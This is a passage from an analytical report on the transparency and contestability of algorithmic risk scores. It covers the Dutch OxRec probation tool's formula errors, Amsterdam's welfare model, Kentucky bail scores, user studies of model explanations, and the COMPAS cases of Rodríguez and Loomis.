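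The first version wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others. The developers reweighted the training data, and the gap shrank. In 2023 the city ran a pilot on about 1,600 live applications. This time the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did, without being better at finding applications that needed investigation. The city ended the project in November 2023.

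Amsterdam's developers could read every curve in the model but did not foresee the second bias, which they found only when they compared flags with investigation results. The city's Participation Council, which represents people on benefits, had earlier opposed Smart Check on the grounds that it treated applicants as suspects, an argument that did not depend on seeing the curves. To its credit, the city took the unusual step of testing the model on live cases and abandoning it when the results were poor.

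### OxRec: the published formula and the running software

A Dutch case shows that officials can publish one formula and use another. The Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool, OxRec, estimates the chance that a suspect or convicted person will reoffend within one or two years. The three Dutch probation organisations began using it in 2018 to help them advise prosecutors and judges, and in 2023 and 2024 they used it about 43,500 times a year. An officer answers 13 questions on topics such as age, earlier violence, drug use, income and neighbourhood. The software adds up a weight for each answer and converts the sum into a percentage. For reoffending of any kind, a chance below 30% counts as low, 30% to 50% as medium and anything higher as high. For violent reoffending, the limits are 10% and 30%.

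According to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, a report by the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid), the developers at Oxford University had published the full formula, including its weights and equations, in scientific journals. The percentage and risk band also appear in the probation report, which goes to the client, the prosecutor and the judge. But probation officers could not see the weights in their software, so they could not tell which answers had produced a high score.

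During 2025 the inspectors read the program code, its version history and the design documents. They found that the software had departed from the published formula in three ways since 2018:

- It applied the prisoners' formula to people who were not in prison, and the other formula to prisoners. This made the risk too high for people outside prison and too low for prisoners.
- It treated prisoners who had served less than six months as if they had not been in prison. Because the formulas were also the wrong way round, the two mistakes cancelled out and these people got the correct formula.
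- It used a weight of 0.512 for drug problems when predicting any new offence. The published weight is 0.571.

The error in the drug weight had a small effect. OxRec's weights act as exponents, so the published weight multiplies a drug user's rate of reoffending by about 1.77, while the weight in the software multiplies it by about 1.67. With no other error, a drug user with a correct score of 40% would have received about 38%. The swapped formulas had a larger effect. Where the inspectors found an overestimate for general reoffending, it averaged 6.2 percentage points, enough to turn a correct 26% into 32% and move someone from low risk to medium.

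The probation service had also left out two facts that the original formula used. The original raises the score for severe mental illness, such as psychosis, but the Dutch version assumes that nobody has it, because the Dutch data did not record it. The service removed migration background to avoid direct discrimination. The developers gave every client 30.75% of the weight for being a migrant, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners in the original data had a migration background. They did not re-estimate the formula without that factor.

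### Why nobody noticed for seven years

An outsider such as a defence lawyer could in principle have caught the swap. She had the client's percentage and could look up the formula, so with the 13 answers the officer had entered, she could have calculated the score and found that it did not match. This would have been harder than working out Dana's PSA score, because OxRec uses decimal weights, an exponential equation and a neighbourhood score derived from official statistics, but a spreadsheet could handle it. The inspectors found 97 published court rulings that mention an OxRec result. The judges cited the risk band, and in a few cases the percentage, to support the probation service's advice.

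People inside the service had little chance of noticing the swap, because scores that are wrong by five or six points still look plausible and officers often never learn whether a client reoffended. No single person or body was responsible for the algorithms. The service had not tested the software well enough to detect the swap, and it did not repeat the check of OxRec's accuracy that the developers had done before it was introduced.

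Its training also discouraged doubt. A podcast for staff said that an officer's own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin. OxRec was only moderately accurate, with an AUC of 0.75 among the Swedish prisoners and 0.68 among 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012, a level the inspectorate calls limited. Those figures are for the correct formula, not the software officers were using.

Officials even cited publication as a reason for confidence. In *Vragen van het lid Van Nispen (SP) aan de Minister voor Rechtsbescherming* (2020), the opposition politician Michiel van Nispen asked the government whether the probation service understood the algorithm. The legal protection minister, Sander Dekker, answered that it did, because the developers had worked transparently and published their peer-reviewed articles in open access. His description of the articles was accurate, but by then the software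 had been using the wrong formulas for two years.

The inspectors concluded that the probation service is transparent about its use of risk instruments but does not use OxRec responsibly.

They found no such faults in the software for three other instruments, STATIC-99R, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007, which the service uses for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. These are simple point tables, and officers can see the points for each answer, so an officer who knows that a factor should add one point can notice when it adds two. This is consistent with the case for simple scores, though one comparison is weak evidence, and the point tables caused other problems. Their manuals run to more than 560 pages. A "high" result on STATIC-99R begins at a 19.6% chance of reoffending, which would be classed as low on OxRec for general reoffending, and officers see only the label, not the percentage.

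The published formula still helped the inspectors find OxRec's faults. They knew that 0.512 was wrong because the scientific article gave 0.571. If a company had kept the weights secret, the inspectors would have needed its specification to tell an error from a design choice. Publication also helped bring the inspectors to the probation service. They said they chose it partly because of earlier criticism that some of OxRec's inputs might be discriminatory, which critics could raise because the inputs were public.

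### A quarter, 21% or 6%

Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's English press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), reports that risk was wrongly assessed in about a quarter of recommendations. The inspectorate's full report has more precise figures.

| Risk band in the software, compared with the intended formula | Any new offence | Violent offence |
|---|---|---|
| Same band | 78.8% | 94.2% |
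| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

The risk band was wrong in about 21% of cases for general reoffending and about 6% for violence. When a member of parliament asked about the "quarter", the state secretary for justice gave these two figures and did not comment on the difference (Van Bruggen (2026), in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het gebruik van foutieve algoritmes bij de reclassering*).

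The inspectorate does not explain how it arrived at a quarter. It may have rounded 21% up, or counted cases in which at least one of the two bands was wrong. That share could be anywhere from 21%, if every case with a wrong violence band also had a wrong general band, to 27%, if no case had both wrong. A quarter falls within that range, so the three figures can all be right.

These figures are shares of possible answer combinations, not of real people. The inspectors created a file with every possible combination, more than 2.9 million, and scored each one twice, once with the intended formula and once as the software did. Each combination counts once, whether it describes a thousand clients or none. The inspectors did not establish how many clients had received a wrong band.

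The inspectors found that the software underestimated general reoffending in 75% of combinations. The press release described this as most cases, and NL Times repeated the claim in its headline, *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026). But OxRec has four answers for time in detention, and three of them are six months or longer. If each answer appears in a quarter of the combinations, three-quarters describe long-serving prisoners, whose risk the swap lowered. That alone could account for most of the 75%.

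The probation service also scores suspects and convicted people who are not in prison, and the swap raised their estimated risk. If they make up a large part of the real caseload, the software may have overestimated risk more often than it underestimated it. Overestimation is the more serious error for a suspect worried about unfair treatment. The probation service's files should show how many clients had been in detention and for how long, which would settle the question.

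The inspectors judged what was "wrong" by comparing the software with the formula as its developers intended it, not with what clients went on to do. Every percentage since 2018 was at least slightly off by that standard, but in most combinations the error was too small to change the band.

### The complaint about neighbourhood and income

The law professor Gijs van Dijck had already raised a different problem with OxRec in 2020. He argued that its neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling, because people with a migration background are concentrated in certain districts. He could make this argument from the list of inputs and knowledge of where people live, without the software.

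Dekker rejected the complaint. He told parliament that the neighbourhood score selects people by socio-economic status, not ethnicity, and that including it makes the estimate more reliable. The inspectors found that neither he nor the probation service had explained why the score could not also be a proxy for ethnicity. Dekker's reply did not answer the complaint, because an input can measure poverty accurately and still put one ethnic group at a disadvantage.

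The service's other defence was that the neighbourhood score hardly mattered. Its staff wrote, in an article with one of OxRec's developers, that a better or worse neighbourhood changed the result by 0 to 2 percentage points on average. This conflicts with the claim that the score noticeably improves the estimate. The inspectors used the figure against the service, reasoning that an input with so little effect probably does not improve the predictions much.

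The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights treats neighbourhood and income level as likely proxies for race or nationality. Under its guidelines, an agency may use them in risk profiling only if it shows, among other things, that they substantially improve the instrument, that no reasonable alternative exists and that the benefits outweigh the harm. The probation service had not compared OxRec's accuracy with and without the two inputs, so the inspectors concluded that its current use of OxRec was prohibited.

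The government has been more cautious, saying in answers published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, in 2026 that OxRec makes no direct distinction by race or ethnicity but that the two inputs might lead to indirect discrimination. Nobody has yet measured whether they do. The inspectors found that a justification was missing, but they did not compare scores or error rates between ethnic groups.

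If neighbourhood and income are removed, the remaining inputs could also take over part of what those two had predicted. The inspectors recommend re-estimating all the weights whenever an input is dropped, because the weights depend on one another. This is statistically sound, but employment or education might then gain weight and become a stronger proxy. A new formula would therefore need a test of its results by group as well as a shorter list of inputs.

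Van Dijck's criticism was specific, public and based on the published inputs, and parliament took it up within weeks. The minister had to explain himself to what Bovens calls a forum. But over the next five years the probation service took no steps to prevent, measure or reduce possible discrimination. Parliament had no independent test to check the minister's answer against, and the issue went no further until the inspectors came.

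### The pause and its aftermath

The inspectors told the probation service and the ministry about their first findings in mid-2025. The service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn but kept using OxRec until 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. The state secretary, Claudia van Bruggen, later told parliament that pausing the tool affected many officers' daily work and that the service had needed time to agree on new procedures. At the usual rate, officers would have used OxRec about 25,000 times between July and the pause, and the formulas were still swapped for part of that time.

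Officers now assess clients with their structured questionnaire alone, and a colleague may review the result. According to Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the service will check all the software before it uses OxRec again and will investigate the neighbourhood and income inputs. The ministry wants the service to resume using the tool once the improvements are complete, and promised parliament a progress report in autumn 2026. Algorithm Register's *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, a February 2026 entry in the national register of government algorithms, lists the tool as "in development" and notes that researchers are repeating the Dutch validation. The entry still read that way in August.

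People with a wrong score have received no remedy so far. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid regrets the errors but says nobody can establish afterwards whether they changed an officer's advice, let alone a sentence, because the advice always rested on human judgement. The ministry is right about the advice, but the service may still be able to correct the scores. The inspectors noted that the service could have used the data it had collected since 2018 to re-estimate the formula. If those data include the original answers, the service could recalculate each score, leaving aside the missing information on mental illness, and notify the people whose band was wrong. A prisoner could then ask a court to review a decision that cited the wrong band.

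The score had some influence on the officers' advice. Their final risk assessments matched OxRec's band in 78% of cases. Some of that agreement would have occurred anyway, since both draw on facts such as criminal history. But officers saw the result just before giving their own verdict and had to explain any departure from it. Some of the five officers the inspectors interviewed said the score could decide doubtful cases.

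The inspectorate and the probation service also disagree about whether OxRec is an AI system. The service argued that it is not, because it does not keep learning. The inspectors consider it a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act, with most duties applying from August 2030, because a statistical method derived its weights from data. They exclude the three instruments for sexual offences because people devised the scoring rules. On their reading, the strictest duties depend on how an instrument's weights were produced, regardless of whether people can read them. *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening* uses OxRec to examine the boundary between classical statistics and artificial intelligence.

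### How Kentucky judges used a public recommendation

Even when the formula is public and the software is correct, the official's decision remains unexplained. A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a defendant's risk level, calculated from a short list of weighted questions, when setting bail. Release without a money payment became the default for defendants at low or moderate risk, but judges could override it.

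Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) compared bail decisions before and after the law. The gap between Black and white defendants in release without money bail grew, partly because judges in counties with mostly white defendants became more lenient than judges elsewhere. Judges were also more likely to override the default for a Black defendant at moderate risk than for a similar white defendant.

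A Black defendant in Kentucky could have checked every point in his score, found no mistake and still have been worse off than a white defendant with the same total. To find this difference, Albright needed records of judges' decisions in many cases, along with each defendant's race and risk level, because the formula did not show it. Judges may know things about a defendant that those records leave out, so the difference does not prove that any one judge discriminated. But it gives a challenger good reason to ask judges to explain their overrides.

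The Kentucky result also complicates the demand for human control in the OxRec case, where Dutch inspectors worried that officers would follow the score too readily. The racial difference in Kentucky arose when judges chose not to follow the score. An agency that publishes its formula and encourages officials to use their judgement still has to record when they depart from the score and for whom.

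### Why these cases cannot settle the question

These instruments are well known because a newspaper, a regulator, a researcher or an organised group took an interest in them, so they are not a random sample. A county that published a point table ten years ago and has never received a complaint doesn't appear here, and it could have a fair instrument or a bad one that nobody has examined. The cases can show that a particular kind of failure happens, such as software that departs from its published formula, but not how often.

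Published instruments also differ from secret ones in ways that could explain the results. Public bodies run all the published instruments described here, and most faced a hearing, a yearly review, an inspectorate or a data protection authority. Lenders and commercial vendors often face less of this scrutiny. An agency may also be more willing to publish a formula it already considers defensible, which would make published instruments look better than secret ones even if publication had no effect. But published instruments could look worse if publication attracts critics who find more faults.

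Opaque instruments have also failed, including Rotterdam's welfare model and New York City's DNA software, while COMPAS remains in use despite years of criticism. A fair comparison would need similar agencies using similar instruments, some with public formulas and some without, and equally thorough inspections of both. Without those inspections, a secret tool with swapped formulas would look no worse than one that worked, as OxRec did for seven years even though its formula was published.

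## Experiments on whether people can use explanations to judge and challenge scores

Researchers can isolate the effect of showing people a formula by giving everyone the same scores and letting only a randomly chosen group see how the model works. They have used this method to study whether people understand a model, whether they notice when it is wrong or unfair, and whether they would challenge the result.

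### Understanding a model and spotting its mistakes

In the most thorough test of a readable formula, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked 3,800 people across four experiments to estimate the sale prices of New York apartments. Most participants had help from a model that added up either two or eight weighted facts about each apartment. Some saw the weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only the facts and the predicted price. The predictions were almost always the same in every version, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

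Participants in the first two experiments guessed each of the model's predictions before seeing it. People who saw the weights of the two-fact model came closest, by a margin far too large to be chance. People who saw all eight weights of the longer model did worst, even worse than those who saw no weights. The researchers made this second comparison only after looking at the data, which makes it weaker evidence, but both experiments gave the same result. The PSA's new-arrest score uses seven factors, so it is closer to the longer model. But its points are small whole numbers, and Dana's lawyer would add them up instead of guessing.

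Understanding the short formula did not change how people used it. In the first experiment, participants who saw its two weights were slightly more confident in its predictions than those given an eight-fact model whose workings were hidden, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but their own estimates were no closer to the model's. The researchers had recruited enough people for an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference.

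To test whether people notice mistakes, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula adds $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms without adjusting for the odd layout. In the first two experiments, people who saw the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who didn't, even though seeing the bathroom weight should have made it easier to object. The last column of the table shows the difference in standard deviations, calculated from the published test statistics. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

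| Experiment | People compared | Set-up | Extra pull of the inflated price on people who saw the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 998 | New York prices | 0.19 |
| 2 | 598 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | 0.34 |
| 3 | 802 | People wrote down their own estimates first | 0.01 |
| 4 | 397 | No warning | 0.37 |
| 4 | 403 | Warning that the apartment was unusual | 0.00 |

The researchers suspect that the weights gave people too much to look at, so they overlooked the strange layout. In the first two experiments, people who had just worked out the model's high price may also have found it hard to move away from that number. Both explanations fit the third experiment, in which people committed to an estimate before seeing the model, and the fourth, in which a one-line warning removed the effect.

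Both remedies would be easy for a court or a probation service to adopt. A Dutch probation officer saw the OxRec result just before giving a verdict, and that order produced poor results in these experiments. The service could ask officers to record their own assessment before seeing the result and have the software flag unusual cases.

The experiments are less informative about people trying to find fault with a score. Participants were in the position of an official who uses a model, and they received a flat fee regardless of accuracy. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues were looking for a weakness when they read the formula, noticed that it would overvalue bathrooms, and came up with the three-bathroom apartment. They write that this would have been harder with a hidden model. The visible weights distracted the participants but helped the researchers find the flaw. A lawyer preparing an objection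 to a point table is more like the researchers than like the participants.

Broader research on explanations of AI advice is no more encouraging about casual users. *In Search of Verifiability*, a 2023 review of such experiments, concludes that explanations have often failed to help people decide when to rely on an AI and in many cases have made them worse at it. Explanations can make people feel more confident, and make the AI seem more useful, without improving their decisions. Some experiments did find better decisions, but the review warns that participants may simply have trusted the AI more blindly, which improves decisions when the AI is usually right.

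### Noticing unfairness

Whether people judge a score to be fair also depends on what they think should count towards it. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) invented cases of decisions made by a computer, such as refusing someone a loan or a promotion. They explained the decisions in four styles, which other researchers have since reused.

| Style | What it tells the person | Example for a refused loan |
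|---|---|---|
| Weights | How strongly each fact counted for or against them | Existing debts: −7 |
| What-if | What would have to change to reverse the decision | £2,000 more income would have been enough |
| Similar case | What happened to a past customer much like them | A borrower with the same income and debts did not repay |
| Group figures | How people in the same categories fared | 30% of borrowers your age did not repay |

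The style of explanation made little difference to most people. Binns and colleagues asked 325 people in the UK to rate decisions in a series of cases on a five-point scale. Each person saw only one style of explanation or none. The styles differed detectably on just two measures, whether the process for loans was fair and whether the factors were appropriate, and explained only about 3% and 6% of the variation in those ratings. Another 65 people saw all four styles applied to the same refusal, and the differences were clearer. Explanations that cited similar cases did worst, especially compared with what-if explanations. Most rejected applicants get one letter and so can't compare explanations, although someone who applies to several lenders might be able to.

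People who said they understood a decision also tended to call the process fair, with a correlation of 0.40 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The link between saying they understood and calling the factors appropriate was about as strong. Binns and colleagues had not expected this second link to be strong, because someone who understands a decision well might see that it used the wrong factors. The study did not test whether people understood the decisions, and people may also say they understand a decision when they agree with it, so the correlation does not show that understanding makes people less critical.

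Interviews with another 19 people show what kinds of objection each style of explanation supports. One person thought −7 for existing debts was out of proportion, an objection that requires seeing the weight. Another complained that the customer couldn't act on a figure about women's bank accounts. Several objected to judging anyone by statistics about other people, and would presumably object to a published formula just as much as to a secret one.

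These invented cases had no right answer about fairness, so the ratings could not show whether anyone had found a real problem. Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, deliberately gave their model a fairness problem. They trained a simple model on the Broward County COMPAS data and included race as an input. Being Black raised the odds that the model would predict reoffending by about 19%. They also used altered data to make a second version of the model, in which race had almost no effect.

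Each of 160 online workers in the United States saw one version of the model and one style of explanation, and rated the fairness of six predictions from 1 to 7. For two of the six, changing only the defendant's race would have reversed the prediction. Participants rated those two as less fair on average. They also rated the version with a strong race effect as less fair than the altered version. So lay people can notice discrimination when an explanation mentions race.

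Participants noticed the dependence on race more readily when the explanation was about the individual defendant. What-if explanations, which stated that a different race would have changed the result, produced the widest gap in fairness ratings between race-dependent predictions and the rest. The statistical support is thin, though. Dodge and colleagues compared two styles of explanation about individual cases with two about the whole model, and only one of the four pairings, what-if explanations against those listing the model's weights, showed a clear difference. Each combination of model and style had about 20 participants.

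The participants who were shown weights saw only rows of plus and minus signs, not numbers, so they could not work out whether race had changed the result in a particular case. They could have done so with a point table, so the experiment does not show that published formulas fail. Anyone who has the full formula can also write their own what-if statements, as Dana's lawyer does when she works out the score without the pending charge. With an opaque instrument, she would depend on the operator to supply them. The experiment suggests that an agency should publish worked examples along with its table.

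Participants' existing views also affected how they judged fairness. A third either thought it fair to use race in predicting crime or had no strong view, and learning that race had decided a case did not lower their ratings. Those who already trusted machine learning became more confident in the model's fairness when they saw how it worked overall. The same explanation can therefore worry some people and reassure others. Dodge and colleagues also noticed that almost everyone who questioned the underlying data had seen group figures or similar cases. One participant suspected that the reoffending rate for Black defendants came from biased data. Participants who saw the model's weights commented on those weights, which fits Chouldechova's objection that a simple formula can hide unrepresentative data.

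Whoever writes an explanation can leave out the sensitive factors. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) tested how this affects people who use AI recommendations to infer occupations from short biographies. Some explanations highlighted words that revealed gender and had nothing to do with the job. Participants who saw these overrode more of the recommendations that followed gender stereotypes. Other explanations highlighted words that looked relevant to the job, and participants who saw those accepted more of the stereotyped mistakes. Participants were reacting to which words were highlighted, and neither kind of explanation helped them tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

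In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), explanations helped participants detect bias that came directly from a protected trait but not bias that came through a proxy. Telling participants about the bias or about the proxy's link to the trait improved their judgements. Gijs van Dijck's complaint about OxRec's neighbourhood score likewise depended on knowledge that was not in the tool's list of inputs.

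### Challenging a decision

People who imagine disputing a decision want the information that a readable formula contains. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) first asked 58 people what they would want to contest about a refused home loan. Of these, 28 named the factors or their weights, and ten named the use of AI at all. When the researchers asked which explanations would best equip an applicant for a challenge, 29% of the choices went to a combination of weights and what-if explanations, 21% to weights alone and 17% to what-ifs alone.

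The main experiment had 267 participants, who read about a fictional applicant called Kim whose loan the bank had refused. Yurrita and colleagues varied four things independently:

- whether Kim learned the weights and what would have changed the result, or only which facts the bank had used
- whether a bank employee checked decisions in which the model had low confidence
- whether Kim had no appeal, could object and send more information to the same system, or could ask a different person for a new decision
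- whether the loan was for a house or a holiday.

An explanation made people rate the information Kim received as fairer, and a right to contest made them rate the procedure as fairer. People who gave higher ratings on either measure also tended to rate the overall process higher. Because the two benefits were separate, a bank that published its weights but heard no appeals would improve its rating for information but not for procedure.

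Yurrita and colleagues found no evidence that checks by an employee helped. They chose a sample size to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a smaller one. In further analysis, they found signs that the checks may even have made the process look less consistent and more biased. Even when Kim could appeal, some participants gave low ratings to Kim's chance to be heard and to influence the outcome. Vaccaro and colleagues, whom they cite, had earlier compared several appeal designs in an experiment and found that none made people think the system was fairer.

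The ratings in Yurrita and colleagues' experiment show that people approve of a right to contest. Because no participant wrote an appeal, the experiment did not test whether an explanation would help Kim find a good argument or persuade the bank.

### Explained court rulings and the intention to appeal

University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin announced a study in November 2026 that did ask people whether they would appeal. The press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (ResponseSource), describes an experiment in which 859 UK adults imagined that a court had used AI to help reach a decision against them. One group read how the AI worked in general, a second read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. All ratings below are on a seven-point scale.

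| Measure | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI works) or 4.33 (how it reached this recommendation) |

Explanations lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 to 0.93 points, but both groups that received explanations stayed above the scale's midpoint of 4, so the average participant was still inclined to appeal. The explanation of the particular recommendation lowered the intention at least as much as the general one did, which is striking because an explanation of one's own case is more likely to contain something to dispute.

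The announcement presents the result as good news for courts, and it may be. Perhaps people who are given no reasons suspect that the decision was unfair and appeal even when it is sound. If an explanation shows them that the ruling was reasonable, it saves them months of effort and leaves the court more time for other cases.

Alternatively, the explanation may discourage people from bringing appeals they should bring. A fluent explanation of a bad ruling may reassure someone who would otherwise have asked a lawyer to review it. The court would then receive fewer appeals and people would trust it more, but its mistakes would go uncorrected.

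The design, as the press release describes it, cannot separate these possibilities, because the researchers varied the explanation but not the quality of the ruling. Suppose four in five rulings are sound, and an explanation lowers the intention to appeal by 1.2 points after a sound ruling and raises it by 0.4 points after an unsound one. That would be an excellent result, and the average intention to appeal would fall by 0.88 points. But the average would fall just as much if the explanation lowered the intention by 0.88 points after every ruling.

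To tell whether an explanation is useful or merely reassuring, the researchers would need to give half the participants a ruling with a real flaw, such as one where the AI had counted a debt the person had already paid. A useful explanation would reduce appeals against the sound ruling but not against the flawed one. If it reduced both equally, it would be working as reassurance.

Some evidence suggests that explanations work by reassuring people. The Dublin researchers report that a feeling of being respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust, but a court can explain an unsound ruling just as respectfully as a sound one. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, who did vary whether the AI was right, found that explanations did not make people more discerning. This is reason for concern but not proof, because participants in that study were judging a stranger's occupation,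 while someone who has lost a case has a strong motive to look for mistakes.

Higher trust and fewer appeals are therefore poor measures of whether an explanation makes a score easier to contest. An explanation that gave people strong grounds for a challenge might well lower their trust, so a court that judged explanations by trust would reject it.

### Volunteers and people with a case of their own

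These studies differ in how closely they resemble the publication of a formula.

| Study | Participants | What they saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | 3,800 | A readable model with its weights shown or hidden | Estimated prices |
| Binns and colleagues | 409 | Explanations written for invented decisions | Rated fairness |
| Dodge and colleagues | 160 | Four kinds of explanation of a simple working model | Rated fairness |
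| Yurrita and colleagues | 267 | Weights and what-ifs for an invented loan refusal | Rated fairness |
| Dublin court study, from ResponseSource | 859 | An account of a court's AI or of its recommendation | Rated trust and intention to appeal |

Only Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues compared showing people a readable formula with hiding the same formula. The other studies tested explanations that could also accompany an opaque model. Their results shouldn't count directly against publishing a formula, because a post-hoc explanation may misdescribe the model, while a published formula is the model if the software follows it. Inattention and prior beliefs could still affect people reading either an explanation or a formula.

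The participants were members of the public, mostly recruited online, not lawyers or caseworkers. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say that experts might behave differently. A public defender who works with the PSA every week has had far more practice than a participant who has just seen ten apartments, and she is looking for errors that help her client. But practice can also make people complacent, especially officials who have no reason to doubt the score. Researchers could test this fairly easily by giving public defenders old case files with planted mistakes, showing half of them the point table and the other half only the final score, and counting how many mistakes each group found in an hour.

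Invented cases also leave out what real people know about themselves. Dana knows whether she missed a hearing last year, but a volunteer imagining being Dana knows only what the researcher has written, and so cannot discover that the record is wrong. A readable score should help an individual most in correcting a wrong record, but none of these studies of fairness ratings or appeals tested whether it does.

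Having something at stake may make people more or less likely to examine and challenge a score. A person who faces jail might study every line of a formula that a paid volunteer would skim, but she might also be frightened, short of time, unable to pay a lawyer, or worried that a complaint will annoy the judge. A real appeal also has a deadline and may have a fee, neither of which applies when a participant rates her intention to appeal as 5 out of 7. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that their participants faced no consequences and could not request a human review. Yurrita and colleagues used a fictional applicant because people tend to call a process fair when it favours them. This makes the experiment cleaner but removes the self-interest that drives most real disputes.

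Research on people in real cases is scarce. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of evaluations in the UK, found no study of how AI-assisted processes in the justice system affected the people whose cases went through them. Evaluators had mostly measured efficiency and how well the tools performed their tasks.

People say they would need more than an explanation to contest a decision. Participants in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) also wanted someone to help them understand the decision, support in challenging it, and clarity about who was responsible for the outcome.

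## Individual challenges and court cases

People who challenge real scores, unlike those volunteers, may face prison, dismissal or the loss of their care. They often have to argue without seeing how an operator or its supplier calculated the score.

### Glenn Rodríguez and question 19

Glenn Rodríguez was 16 when police arrested him for his part in an armed robbery in which an employee died. In July 2016, after about 26 years in prison, he went before New York's parole board. He had gone a decade without a disciplinary infraction, but the board denied him parole, citing his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct.

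Rebecca Wexler, a lawyer Rodríguez wrote to for help, tells his story in *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017). Rodríguez had the form with the answers staff had recorded for him. Question 19 asked whether he appeared to have "notable disciplinary issues", and a prison employee had wrongly ticked yes. Without the instrument's weights, neither Rodríguez nor the parole board could look up how much that answer counted.

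Rudin and colleagues say Rodríguez could not show that the mistake mattered, but by Wexler's account he came close. He compared forms with other prisoners and found a man whose answers matched his own except on question 19. When staff later reassessed another prisoner and changed only that answer, the man's score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale. This is good evidence that the question carried a lot of weight, though a secret formula might have combined it differently with Rodríguez's other answers. With a point table, he could have worked out the effect in a minute without needing to see other prisoners' forms.

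He also noticed that some men with recent violence on their records had low misconduct scores because staff had ticked "no" on their forms. This supports a complaint about the instrument as well as his own form, because one employee's impression could apparently outweigh years of official records.

In September 2016 the prison's rehabilitation coordinator agreed that the answer should be changed before Rodríguez's next hearing, but nobody changed it. He filed a formal grievance, and in January 2017 he went back to the board with the same high score. The board released him anyway, after a commissioner remarked on how young he had been at the time of the crime.

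Secrecy had made the error hard to prove, but publishing the formula would not have corrected the form, because the coordinator already agreed with him. He needed an official who was required to rerun the score by a deadline. Six years later, Fordham law professor Martha Rayner was still criticising the lack of transparency around the parole board's version of COMPAS (Fordham Law, 2023).

### State v. Loomis

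Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. A report prepared for sentencing rated him high on all three COMPAS risk scales. The judge cited the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk tools in ruling out probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

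According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis could see a bar chart of his scores and a list of 21 questions with his recorded answers, such as 12 earlier arrests, but not the weights or the calculation. He argued that defendants have a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and that he could not check the accuracy of a secret method. The court replied that he could check the answers, that the judge had seen the same report, and that he could use other evidence to argue that the scores were wrong.

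That reply deals with only some possible errors. A defendant in Loomis's position can spot a wrong answer but, like Rodríguez, cannot tell whether it mattered. He has no way to spot a fault in the calculation, such as the swapped formulas in the OxRec software.

Because the formula was secret, the court also could not determine how COMPAS used gender. Loomis said the tool treated being male as a risk factor. The state said it assessed everyone the same way and then compared each person with others of the same sex. Neither side could prove its account. The court accepted the use of gender because it improves accuracy, and the Broward County figures for women support that reasoning. A published formula would have settled the factual dispute, but the parties could still have disagreed about whether the practice was fair.

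Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but complained that the judges had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and had received few answers. The court "needed all the help it could get," she wrote, but it had refused Northpointe's request to file a brief.

The court upheld the sentence and set conditions for future cases. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and a score cannot be the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision. Judges must also give reasons for the sentence that are independent of the score. Besides the warning about secrecy, any report that includes a COMPAS score must tell judges that nobody has yet validated the tool on a Wisconsin population and that some studies suggest it may disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk.

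Even proof that the COMPAS score was miscalculated would probably not have helped Loomis. The trial judge said afterwards that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence if the judge had never mentioned the score. However, nobody can test the judge's claim, and at sentencing he had listed the risk tools among his reasons. According to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017. That left the ruling in place without endorsing it.

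### Houston's teachers

Ten months after the Wisconsin ruling, a federal court in Texas was much less willing to accept secrecy. Houston's school district scored teachers on how much their students' test results had grown compared with the state average, and it aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. The scores measured past performance instead of predicting an event, so the system was not strictly a risk instrument, but the teachers faced the same obstacle as Loomis.

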